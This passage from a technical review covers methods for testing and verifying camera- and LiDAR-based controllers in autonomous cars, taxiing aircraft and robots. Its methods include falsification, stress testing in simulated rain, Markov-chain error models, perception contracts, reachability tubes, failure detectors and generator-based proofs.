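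The number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits, so Dreossi and colleagues varied only the brightness and the car's sideways position and distance in pictures of a car on a desert road. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran each network on 1,000 pictures spread evenly over the three settings, then interpolated to predict its output for the rest. On 300 random pictures, the predictions differed from AlexNet's actual output in 8.7% of cases and from Inception-v3's in 17.3%.

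AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, so the team used such pictures in the full model. The table shows the results for six starting conditions. The score is the robustness value, which for this requirement is the smallest distance to the vehicle during the run.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
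| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |

A score of −24.60 probably means that the simulated car travelled 24.6 m past the obstacle, because the model does not stop the car on impact. To check that perception was the cause, Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle to the side of the road, where AlexNet was predicted to recognise it. The score then rose to 9.09 for 27 mph and 45 m, and to 12.41 for 31 mph and 56 m.

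The braking controller also seems partly responsible for the crash. A car at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking gently, at 2.1 m/s². A better controller could probably have avoided the crash even with AlexNet's error.

Inception-v3 missed a car in an isolated picture that corresponded to a distance of 4.88 m, where the radar had already taken over. From that distance, the simulated car crashed at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever the classifier reported, so retraining the network on this picture would not have prevented any of those crashes.

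In another test, a small network had to detect cows on the road in Udacity's driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, without first computing a region of uncertainty. Most of the misclassified images they tried made the car hit the cow.

### Failures that the decomposition can miss

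The region of uncertainty contains every perception-caused failure only if the real classifier can do no worse than one that is always wrong. This holds when a correct answer never makes a run less safe, but it can fail when a controller reacts to the pattern of answers over time. For example, a car might brake after three detections in a row and switch to its radar after ten misses in a row, with both happening early enough to stop. The car is then safe whether the classifier is always right or always wrong. But if the classifier misreads every other image, the car neither brakes nor switches to the radar, and the search never examines this case because it lies outside the region.

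Even inside the region, one misread image may not be enough to make the whole system fail. At 25 mph, a car takes 0.9 seconds to travel from 40 m to 30 m from an obstacle, and a camera recording 20 images per second captures about 18 in that time. The danger depends on how many of them the network misreads. If dim light or an unusual position causes the error, the network will probably misread many in a row, so a tester should follow the error through the whole approach.

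The method also needs a clear definition of "always wrong". A network that estimates a distance or a heading can err in either direction and by any amount, and the most harmful error depends on the state. In the pixel-by-pixel taxiing test, the search sent the aircraft off the left side of the runway by first steering it right. A substitute that always erred to the left would have missed that failure.

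The search can find only errors that its image settings can produce. For example, a search over position, distance and brightness would have missed the errors that the aircraft's own shadow caused in TaxiNet. The map of safe starting conditions comes from a limited number of simulations, so its boundary is approximate. Dreossi and colleagues present their method as a way to find failures, and suggest that it could provide a proof if a verifier replaced the sampling and covered the whole region.

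### Perception errors in simulated rain

Some perception systems consist of several modules with a memory, so an error in one image can affect the system's output seconds later. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) modifies adaptive stress testing (AST) to find such errors. Its version, Perception Adaptive Stress Testing (PAST), disturbs the sensor data to search for large errors in the system's estimates rather than vehicle crashes.

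The tested system uses LiDAR, whose measurements form a cloud of points. One network detects vehicles in the cloud, a Kalman filter tracks them, and another network predicts where they will go. The data were 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

A tracking failure occurred when the system's estimate of a vehicle's position was more than 2 m off or the system lost track of the vehicle. A prediction failure occurred when the predicted final position was more than 15 m off.

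A small experiment removed points from a single vehicle, each with probability 0.1. If n of the m available points disappear, the disturbance has the likelihood

p(a) = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Each additional missing point makes a disturbance nine times less likely, so the search looks for a failure with as few missing points as possible. It found one with 15 points missing at a single time step. The detected heading flipped by almost 180°, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an attack that removes the points the detector relies on most, removed 112 points over several steps.

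As with the steady sensor drift described earlier, the most likely failure is atypical. Under this disturbance model, about a tenth of the vehicle's points ordinarily disappear at every step, but the search left every other step untouched.

For the main experiment, Delecki and colleagues simulated rain with a physical model that removes points, shifts them and adds reflections from raindrops. Tree search chose among three rain rates at each step, and random search had the same number of attempts. The table shows averages over the scenes. An observation is one detection of the vehicle before the failure.

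| Failures counted | Method | Rain (mm/h) | Scenes with a failure | Observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | ISO | none | 69.1% | 5.75 |
| | Random search | 20–40 | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| | PAST | 20–40 | 51.2% | 7.54 |
| | Random search | 5–15 | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| | PAST | 5–15 | 31.7% | 8.63 |
| Prediction only | Random search | 5–15 | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| | PAST | 5–15 | 29.3% | 9.46 |

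In heavy rain, PAST roughly doubled the number of scenes where a failure was found, but its advantage was smaller in lighter rain. It took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random search and 200 for ISO. When the team counted both tracking and prediction failures, every failure was a tracking failure, because the system lost the vehicle before it could make a bad prediction. ISO found no prediction failures.

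ISO removed an average of 8.1% of the affected vehicle's points, compared with a reported 0.041% for PAST in heavy rain. The PAST figure is surprisingly small, since 0.041% is less than one point unless the vehicle has more than 2,400 points. Either most of the heavy-rain failures came from points that the rain shifted or added, or the reported unit is wrong.

The experiment can't show how often rain would cause a crash, because the recorded drive continues the same way whatever the perception system reports. In one scene, rain made a vehicle that was accelerating straight ahead appear to turn into the test car's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this could cause unnecessary hard braking, but the experiment did not feed the prediction to a planner. A 2 m position error also counts the same whether the vehicle is just ahead or far away. The other drivers in the recordings behaved as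 people do in dry weather.

### Replacing TaxiNet with a table of its errors

To find out how perception errors affect the vehicle, researchers can keep the controller and the dynamics and replace the camera and network with a simple model of their errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for a 24-layer version of TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023).

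They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then compared the network's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images from an industrial partner. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
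| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These shares become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the chain draws an estimated position and heading, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to a new class. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the exact probability that the aircraft reaches a forbidden state, which is one more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35° off the taxiway's direction.

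The table shows how the loop can fail. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the network often reads its heading as left, so the controller steers right. If the network reads the heading as left again when the aircraft is pointing right, the controller steers further right and the aircraft exceeds the 35° heading limit. The published probabilities imply that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight has about an 8% chance of leaving the taxiway within ten steering decisions, and a 10% chance of exceeding the heading limit.

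These risks may reflect the model more than the aircraft. With so few classes, one wrong turn moves the aircraft by a whole class, whereas a real aircraft would turn gradually and could correct its course sooner. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer classes and to check the model with hardware simulations.

They also added a guard that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns that accompanied large errors on other images. The guard accepted 82.1% of images, and on these the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million attempts. But a second picture from the same place in the same light will probably resemble the first, so the true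 rate could be far higher.

The main calculation is exact only for the estimated probabilities. To account for the limited number of images, the team used FACT to calculate confidence intervals. Within two hours, FACT could handle a horizon of only four steps, while PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The intervals still assume that the images are independent, representative samples of what the aircraft will encounter.

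The chain also draws the error at each step independently of the previous one. In effect, it redraws the lighting at every step, which understates the danger of a long run of errors, just as redrawing an image generator's latents does. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) accounts for lighting, one cause of persistent errors, by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and building a separate error table for each.

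*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in the transition probabilities by estimating a range for each one from sample runs. It derives a safety guarantee that covers these ranges, then checks whether the guarantee still applies in the environment where the system will operate. However, it also samples new environmental conditions at each time step.

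### Perception contracts

A model of perception can also state which errors are possible without assigning them probabilities. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, divide the state space into cells and allow a set of estimates z for each true value m:

‖z − (Aᵢm + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ

The centre of the set, Aᵢm + bᵢ, comes from a linear regression on at least 300 images per cell, so it includes the network's typical bias in that cell. The radius rᵢ comes from the safety requirement instead of the images. An optimiser looks for the estimate nearest the centre that would make the controller violate an invariant (a condition that must hold after every step), and rᵢ is slightly less than the distance to that estimate.

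The closed loop is then provably safe as long as every estimate stays within its set. Hsieh and colleagues measure the share of test images for which the real network's estimate does so, and call this share the precision.

One test used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, in the steering system of a simulated electric car. The images showed roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%, but it was very low near the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. Results for a farm robot that drives between rows of crops followed the same pattern.

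The choice of invariant explains this. Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's tracking error never increase. Suppose a simpler controller estimates the car's offset p from the lane centre as p̂ and corrects by half of that estimate at each step, so the next offset is p − 0.5p̂. When the car is 1 m off centre, an estimation error of up to 1 m in either direction can't increase the offset. At 0.1 m off centre the limit is 0.1 m, and at the exact centre any error increases the offset.

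If the invariant instead requires the car to stay within 2 m of the centre, the pattern reverses. The controller can then tolerate an error of 4 m at the centre, 3 m when the car is 1 m off, and 2 m at the edge. Low precision can therefore result from an invariant that is too strict, even if the network's errors are harmless.

Hsieh and colleagues warn that the precision is not a probability of safety, partly because the test images do not reflect how often each situation occurs. At ten images per second, a precision of 90% leaves about one estimate per second outside its set. Such an estimate may do no harm, but once it occurs, the proof no longer covers the run. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, a later paper by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, adds a statistical bound, which shows with at least 90% confidence that the precision exceeds 90%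 in parts of the state space.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) turned this approach into a general theory. A perception contract is a logical formula that defines which pairs of true and estimated values are allowed. For every allowed pair, the controller must preserve the invariant when it acts on the estimate. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that covers all the pairs observed in a set of images, and a verifier looks for an allowed pair that breaks the invariant. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm revises the formula and tries again.

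Engineers can prove that the system is safe if the network meets the contract, but they can only test whether it does, because no one can specify every image a camera might record in a given state.

The contract also makes those tests more informative. A car on a dry road may recover from an error that would make it skid on a wet road. A test that checks only for crashes would pass the dry run, but a contract that covers both conditions would flag the error.

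The early contracts dealt mainly with steering along a straight lane, which involves only three state variables. *Refining perception contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to two flight control systems, with six and twelve state variables. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) instead starts from the network's estimate and learns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller can use this set while it is running.

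*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses perception contracts to find the lighting and other conditions in which an automated landing system works. The method requires a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the goal, to keep decreasing for every estimate the contract allows. The aircraft then stays safe and also converges on its intended path.

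*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract during operation to infer which true states are consistent with the camera image, so the controller can prepare for the most dangerous of them. But this protection also depends on the network meeting its contract, which the researchers check only on sample data.

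## Computing unsafe starting states from simulated camera images

A perception contract specifies which errors a controller can tolerate, but engineers still have to find where the real network makes worse ones. Chakraborty and Bansal do this with a method between testing and proof. They render the camera image at every point of a grid over the vehicle's possible states and record the controller's action at each point. From these actions they calculate which starting states end in failure, without simulating a run from each one.

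The result is the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which the closed loop enters a forbidden state within a time limit. In the taxiing task, the tube contains every state off the runway and the states on the runway from which the controller will steer the aircraft off within that limit.

### The value function

Let l(s) be the safety margin in state s, which is 10 − |p| for taxiing. The value function Vₖ(s) is the smallest margin during the next k steps of a run that starts at s. It is the robustness score ρ of that run, and the tube consists of the states where it is zero or negative. The calculation starts with no steps left and works backwards:

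V₀(s) = l(s)
Vₖ(s) = min{ l(s), Vₖ₋₁(s′) }

Here s′ is the state the controller's action leads to. The smallest margin over k steps is the smaller of the margin now and the smallest margin over the k − 1 steps that follow from s′.

Suppose an aircraft passes four points on the runway, A to D, and at each point it is 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 m to the right of the centreline. The controller normally brings it 3 m closer to the centreline between points. At B, some painted stripes mislead the network if the aircraft is 6 or 9 m out, and the controller steers it 3 m further out. At C, the controller makes the same mistake if the aircraft is 9 m out. The table shows where each action leads and the resulting value.

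| Position | Margin | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 | to 0 m, V = 10 | to 0 m, V = 10 | to 0 m, V = 10 | V = 10 |
| 3 m | 7 | to 0 m, V = 7 | to 0 m, V = 7 | to 0 m, V = 7 | V = 7 |
| 6 m | 4 | to 3 m, V = 4 | to 9 m, V = −2 | to 3 m, V = 4 | V = 4 |
| 9 m | 1 | to 6 m, V = −2 | to 12 m, V = −2 | to 12 m, V = −2 | V = 1 |
| 12 m | −2 | V = −2 | V = −2 | V = −2 | V = −2 |

At D the run is over, so each value equals the margin. At C, an aircraft 9 m out has a margin of 1, but its next position has a value of −2, so its value is also −2. At B, an aircraft 6 m out moves to the unsafe position 9 m out at C, so it gets −2 as well. At A, the controller correctly steers an aircraft from 9 m to 6 m, but this start is also unsafe because the aircraft next reaches the stripes at B. Checking only the image at A would not reveal the problem.

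The calculation needs 12 images, one for each position on the runway at A, B and C. Simulating a separate run from each of those positions would take 23 images, because many runs pass through the same states and each run would need its own images of them. The saving grows with the length of the runs.

Chakraborty and Bansal use the continuous-time version of the update, a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

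min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(s, π̂(s)), l(s) − V } = 0,  V(s, T) = l(s)

π̂(s) is the action that the controller takes when it receives the image rendered at s, and T is the end of the run. The first term keeps V constant along a run, and the second stops it from exceeding the current margin.

### Unsafe starts on the runway

For taxiing, the grid had 101 values each for the position across the runway (−11 to 11 m), the distance along it (100 to 250 m) and the heading (−28° to 28°). This required about 1.03 million images of 360 by 200 pixels. Rendering them, running the network and computing the tube took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate from nine timed runs that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days.

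They also computed the tube for an aircraft with perfect perception. Many of the states that were unsafe only with the real network lay near the runway's edges, with the aircraft pointing away from the centreline. In those states, little of the runway is visible and the network's errors were unusually large.

The tube was also surprisingly large for starts on the right-hand side of the runway, 110 m along it. In a simulated run from one of these states, the network misidentified some markings (a pedestrian crossing, according to the paper) as the centreline and steered the aircraft towards them and off the runway. When the researchers covered the markings with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly.

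At 9 pm, the same start was safe because the markings were too dark to mislead the network. To check this, Chakraborty and Bansal pasted the markings into the night image at different brightnesses, and the error in the estimated position fell as the markings got darker. But darkness caused other failures. An aircraft that started near the left edge, 190 m along the runway, stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, when the network could not detect the centreline.

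A random search needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the markings. At about 5.7 seconds per run, the speed that the 67.5-day estimate implies, this takes 14 minutes. Random search is therefore much faster for finding a single example, but the tube shows where all the failing starts lie, and an odd bulge in it can point to a cause that nobody was looking for.

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), a later study of the same runway, reports a tube that fills 25.75% of the state space in one test condition. This is not a failure rate for ordinary taxiing, because the tube includes states already off the runway, which make up about 9% of the grid, and starts from which no controller could recover.

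### An indoor robot with five state variables

The second case study is a wheeled robot that drives through an office to a goal. A network receives a camera image, the robot's forward and turning speeds, and the goal, and outputs a nearby point to drive to. A planner then computes a smooth path to that point. The state consists of the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and both speeds.

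Here Chakraborty and Bansal compute the set of states from which the robot reaches the goal without a collision, and count all others as unsafe. Their grid of positions, headings and speeds had 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 points, about 24 million. The calculation took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating a run from every point would have taken an estimated 11,000 days. Some of the rendering was probably avoidable, because the image depends only on position and heading, and the grid has only 54,621 combinations of those. The network would still have to run at every grid point.

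The researchers traced the unsafe states to several causes:

- Close to furniture, the robot turned too little and hit table corners and chair legs, which its camera could see only in part. Starting further back gave it a better view, and it reached the goal.
- It tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow for it, such as one between a chair and a table.
- It drove into one particular wall as if the way were clear. After the researchers gave this wall the colour of another one, the network chose a point on the open floor.
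- It drove into a glass door, through which the floor was visible.

They do not compute a separate result for perfect perception because, they argue, an ideal controller could avoid a collision from any free position. That can't be quite right, since a robot with limited braking can't stop in time if it is moving fast just in front of a wall. Some of the unsafe states near obstacles may therefore be unsafe even with perfect perception.

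Finding these causes meant looking through images and runs by hand. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) automates this step. A vision-language model writes an explanation of each failure, and a language model sorts the explanations into groups. On recordings of robots failing at kitchen tasks, the explanations matched those of experts in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones, as judged by another language model. An engineer should therefore confirm a suggested cause with an experiment, such as covering the markings or repainting the wall.

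### Why the tube is approximate

The method renders images only at grid points. If an action in the worked example took the aircraft to 7.5 m at C, the method would interpolate between the values at 6 m and 9 m, which are 4 and −2. The result, 1, would count as safe, but whether the aircraft is actually safe there depends on the network's output for the image at 7.5 m. In the taxiing study, neighbouring points are 0.22 m apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56° apart in heading. The indoor grid is much coarser. If its 21 headings cover the full circle, they are about 17° apart, and a chair leg can enter or leave the image between two of them.

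The tube can therefore be too small or too large, so it doesn't prove that a state is safe or unsafe. Testers can confirm that a state is unsafe by simulating a run from it, but they can't confirm every safe state this way. Proving safety requires a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) computes such sets by replacing the camera with a learned image model, but its guarantees hold only for that model.

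One image also stands for everything the camera might record in a given state. Each tube applies to one time of day and one kind of weather, and a skid mark or a wet patch would require a new one. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* avoids this limitation by replacing the images with bounded perception errors e:

Vₖ(s) = min{ l(s), minₑ Vₖ₋₁(s′ₑ) }

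When the controller acts on the estimate s + e, the next state is s′ₑ. On a taxiing grid of the same size, the calculation took at most two seconds because it didn't render any images. In a test with a simulated rover, 10,000 random runs from each state missed many of the unsafe states that the calculation found. The drawback is that the method allows any error within the bounds in any state, including errors that the network would never make there.

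The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Adding two more variables with 101 values each would make the taxiing grid 10,201 times larger and increase the computation time from 6.5 hours to about seven and a half years.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) therefore replaces the grid with a neural network that learns the value function. Training penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Time of day and cloud cover are extra inputs, so a single network covers six conditions on one runway. Computing the value function this way took about 15 hours, compared with 19 on a grid, a modest saving with so few conditions. Learning the value function also introduces error.

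In these tests, neither clouds nor the aircraft's evening shadow made much difference. Both had mattered for Boeing's TaxiNet, but the network tested here is different and averages neighbouring pixels before estimating the position.

### A detector trained on the unsafe images

Gupta and colleagues trained a detector to classify camera images directly, because a moving aircraft's true state isn't available to check against the tube. They computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two sky conditions (clear and overcast). For each tube, they rendered images of 20,000 random states and labelled an image unsafe if its state lay inside the tube.

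They tested the detector at 5 pm on the same three runways and on two new ones. It recognised between 90.3% and 97.4% of the unsafe images. Its mistakes were mostly near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines on one test runway, because no training runway had yellow lines.

Labeling states by the size of the perception error would have been misleading, because the aircraft recovered from some states with a large error and left the runway from others with a small one. Disagreement among five versions of the perception network was no better a guide, because in some unsafe states all five agreed on a wrong estimate.

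The 2024 study adds a guarantee on recall, the share of unsafe images that the detector flags. It sets the detector's threshold low enough to flag almost all of a set of unsafe images held out from training. With 1,000 such images and a target of 99.5%, the detector has to flag at least 996. It then flags a new unsafe image with a probability of at least 99.5%, provided that the image comes from the same distribution. In the study, this meant flagging any image to which the detector assigned at least a 1.9% probability of being unsafe. The table shows the results for clear evenings, a time of day absent from the training data.

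| Airport | In training data | Recall, 50% threshold | Accuracy, 50% threshold | Recall, 1.9% threshold | Accuracy, 1.9% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | yes | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | no | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | no | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

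At Newark, recall was below 99.5%, which can happen because the guarantee doesn't cover new runways. At San Francisco, the detector flagged nearly every unsafe image but also many safe ones. The guarantee also applies to single images, not whole runs, and the labels come from an approximate tube.

### Slowing down when the detector raises an alarm

When the detector flags an image, a fallback controller can take over. Gupta and colleagues tested one that reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image and leaves the steering to the original controller. It shrank the tube from 25.75% of the state space to 18.24%. With the improved detector, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced the tube to 14.83%, which is 42% less than without a fallback.

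These reductions may partly reflect how the studies model the aircraft. At 25 images per second, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop, but the tubes cover only 8 seconds in the first study and 10 in the second. A slower aircraft may leave the runway after the calculation ends. In the studies' equations, the aircraft can also turn at the same rate whatever its speed, so at half the speed it turns twice as tightly. In the equations of Katz and colleagues, where the steering angle sets the path, slowing down would hardly change the path, and the fallback would help mainly by stopping the aircraft in time.

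Another fallback replaces the network's estimates with GPS readings that have a typical error of 1 m in position and 1° in heading. It also shrank the tube considerably, but an aircraft with such readings could use them all the time, not only after an alarm.

### Retraining and the failures it adds

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the perception network. They took images from the unsafe states at Grant County, in clear weather in the morning and at night. They labelled these images with the true position and heading and added them to the original training data. They had to repeat the added images so that the network would learn from them without forgetting the original data.

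The tube's volume fell by 20%. On 125 random runs at Atlanta, which contributed no failure images, the average prediction error fell by 10%. However, some starts at Atlanta that were safe with the original network became unsafe. The aircraft also still left the runway where another runway merges from the right, a view missing from the added images. The study doesn't compare adding failure images with adding an equal number of ordinary ones.

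## Proving a camera-based controller safe with an image generator

Chakraborty and Bansal's tubes leave the states between grid points unchecked and allow only one image per state. A proof has to cover every state and every image the camera could record in each state. Since no one can specify all those images, Katz and colleagues prove properties of the images their taxiing generator can produce. This set is defined exactly as every image G(s, z) with both latents between −0.8 and 0.8.

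### Joining the generator to the controller

Katz and colleagues feed the generator's 8-by-16 image directly into the perception network, joining the two into one larger network. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and the two latents, and its outputs are the estimates p̂ and θ̂. The image is an internal layer, so the verifier works with four input numbers instead of 128 pixels.

They divide the state space, from −11 to 11 m and from −30° to 30°, into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total. Each cell is 0.17 m wide and covers 0.47° of heading. For each cell c, a network verifier finds the smallest steering angle

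φ_min = min over s in c and z in Z of [−0.74p̂(s, z) − 0.44θ̂(s, z)]

and the largest, φ_max, where Z is the whole range of the latents. The verifier, a modified version of a program called DeepZ, bounds the network's output over the whole cell at once. If the bound is too loose, it splits the inputs into smaller boxes and bounds each box separately, until the result is within 0.0001 of the true optimum.

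The taxiing equations then give a rectangle that contains every possible next state:

p_min + vΔt sin θ_min ≤ p′ ≤ p_max + vΔt sin θ_max
θ_min + (v/L)Δt tan φ_min ≤ θ′ ≤ θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max

This works because sine and tangent both increase over the angles involved. Every cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as a possible successor of c.

Take the cell that contains an aircraft 4 m from the centreline and heading 2° away from it. With perfect perception, the controller would steer at about −3.9°. Suppose the verifier finds that the generated images lead to steering angles between −5° and −3°. The table follows the cell through a one-second step.

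| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Position now | 3.95 m | 4.13 m |
| Heading now | 1.88° | 2.34° |
| Steering angle | −5.00° | −3.00° |
| Position after 1 s | 4.12 m | 4.33 m |
| Heading after 1 s | −3.14° | −0.66° |

The new rectangle overlaps three columns of cells in position and six rows in heading, so this cell has 18 possible successors.

### Safe cells and inconclusive cells

To find the safe cells, the method works backwards from the runway edge. It marks every cell that extends beyond 10 m, then every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until it finds no more cells to mark. Written as a formula, F(c) = 1 for cells beyond the edge, and for all others

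F(c) = max over successors c′ of F(c′)

If F(c) = 0, every successor of cell c also has F = 0, so an aircraft that starts in c stays on the runway however long it taxis. A marked cell is inconclusive, because the aircraft may never enter the successor that caused the mark.

Katz and colleagues publish a map of the safe cells but don't report how many there are. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it provably stays on the runway. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has too little time to turn.

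ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, later repeated the analysis with their own tools and classified 90% of cells as safe. This is probably a share of the cells on the runway. About 9% of the grid lies off the runway, so 90% of the whole grid would leave only about 1% for unsafe starts on the runway, and no controller could save an aircraft that starts at the very edge pointing 30° outwards.

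The successor lists also show where the aircraft ends up. Katz and colleagues started with all cells within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the runway's direction, and repeatedly replaced each cell with its successors. After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region near the centre and stopped changing. Once a step leaves the set unchanged, every later step does too, so the aircraft stays in that region.

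The computed set settles at 16 seconds, but this time depends on the details of the calculation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues give 20 seconds for the same method, and another team measured 22 seconds when it reran the method.

Both results cover only generated images. They also assume that the taxiing equations are exact, with a constant speed and no skidding.

### Over-approximation within a step and across steps

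*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons why the computed sets are larger than necessary.

One-step error arises because the method combines extremes that can't occur together. With perfect perception, the steering angle in the example cell ranges from −4.08° to −3.75°. To get the highest new heading, the method adds the gentlest steering, −3.75°, to the highest current heading, 2.34°. But the controller steers at −3.75° only where the heading is 1.88°. At 2.34°, it steers at −3.96° or more sharply. The true range of new headings is 0.39° wide, but the method gives a range of 0.80°.

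Multi-step error comes from rounding each step's result up to whole cells. In the worked example, the rectangle extends only 8 mm into one of its three columns, yet the next step starts from the full width of that column. Rounding increases the range of positions from 0.21 m to 0.52 m, and it recurs at every step.

Composition reduces the one-step error by adding the dynamics to the joined network. The verifier then bounds the next state directly and can account for steering's dependence on the state. Cai and colleagues first added the dynamics as an extra layer and used the verifier α,β-CROWN. This failed on the taxiing task because the verifier's early, rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90°, where the tangent becomes infinite.

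They then used nnenum, a program that computes a ReLU network's outputs exactly and tracks how each output depends on the inputs. They completed the step with a linear approximation of the dynamics and a bound on its error. This is practical only for networks of moderate size.

Unrolling reduces the multi-step error by chaining two or more copies of the generator, controller and dynamics into one network, so the method rounds to whole cells less often. Each extra copy makes the network larger and adds two latents to its inputs. With two-step unrolling, the method must also compute the one-step sets so that it doesn't skip every other second.

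In Cai and colleagues' study, composition reduced one cell's possible successors from 18 to 13. The table shows the later results. The converged set starts from the same region that Katz and colleagues used, and the computing time is for the whole grid, converted to the equivalent on a single machine.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the converged set | Time until the set converges | Computing time |
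|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Katz and colleagues | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
| One-step composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Two-step unrolling | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The baseline's converged set is 175% larger than the one from two-step unrolling, but unrolling took 77 times as long as one-step composition. All three rows describe the same aircraft and controller, so later convergence doesn't mean that the aircraft takes longer to reach the centre.

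The extra precision can decide whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells to save time, the baseline and one-step composition could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway after 3 seconds, but two-step unrolling could. With a perception network trained for less time, the baseline failed at 15 seconds and both new methods succeeded.

Akinwande and colleagues combine unrolling with two other remedies. They split inconclusive cells into smaller ones, and they stop the forward calculation partway and work backwards from the unsafe states to show that none of the states reached so far can lead to failure.

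### What happens between camera frames

A proof that checks the aircraft's position only when a new image arrives can miss a brief failure. Suppose the aircraft is 9.97 m from the centreline and pointing 3° outwards. With perfect perception, it steers back at 8.7°, but it still crosses the edge by about 1.5 cm a third of a second later. It is back at 9.85 m when the next image arrives.

Taking images more often makes a cell-based proof harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that the share of safe cells fell from 90% with one image per second to 89% with two, 76% with ten and 0% with a hundred. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft moves at most 2.5 cm sideways, but rounding can advance the computed set by a whole 17 cm cell. At that rate, the set can spread across the runway in little more than a second, even if the real aircraft is steering correctly.

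Their solution lets the steering change continuously but keeps a longer time step for moving between cells. In each cell, they replace the generator and controller with a linear function of the state plus a bounded error. A standard reachability program can then treat the motion as a differential equation and compute every state the aircraft passes through. The linear function must hold wherever the aircraft goes during the step, so they fit it to a region larger than the cell and enlarge that region if the computed motion leaves it.

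With continuous steering, this method classed 84% of cells as safe. However, the error bounds came from sampling the network's output, so the result is a proof only if a network verifier confirms them. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried two verifiers. For around 80% of cells, neither could confirm or refute the bounds, even though α,β-CROWN ran for up to 12 hours per cell. The bounds held for most of the remaining cells, but in a few the true error exceeded the bound by about 5%. After the team widened all the bounds by 10%, the method still classed 83% of cells as safe, but for most of the grid this is an estimate rather than a proof. Their results for fixed numbers of images per second also rely on sampled bounds.

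### A generator without latent variables

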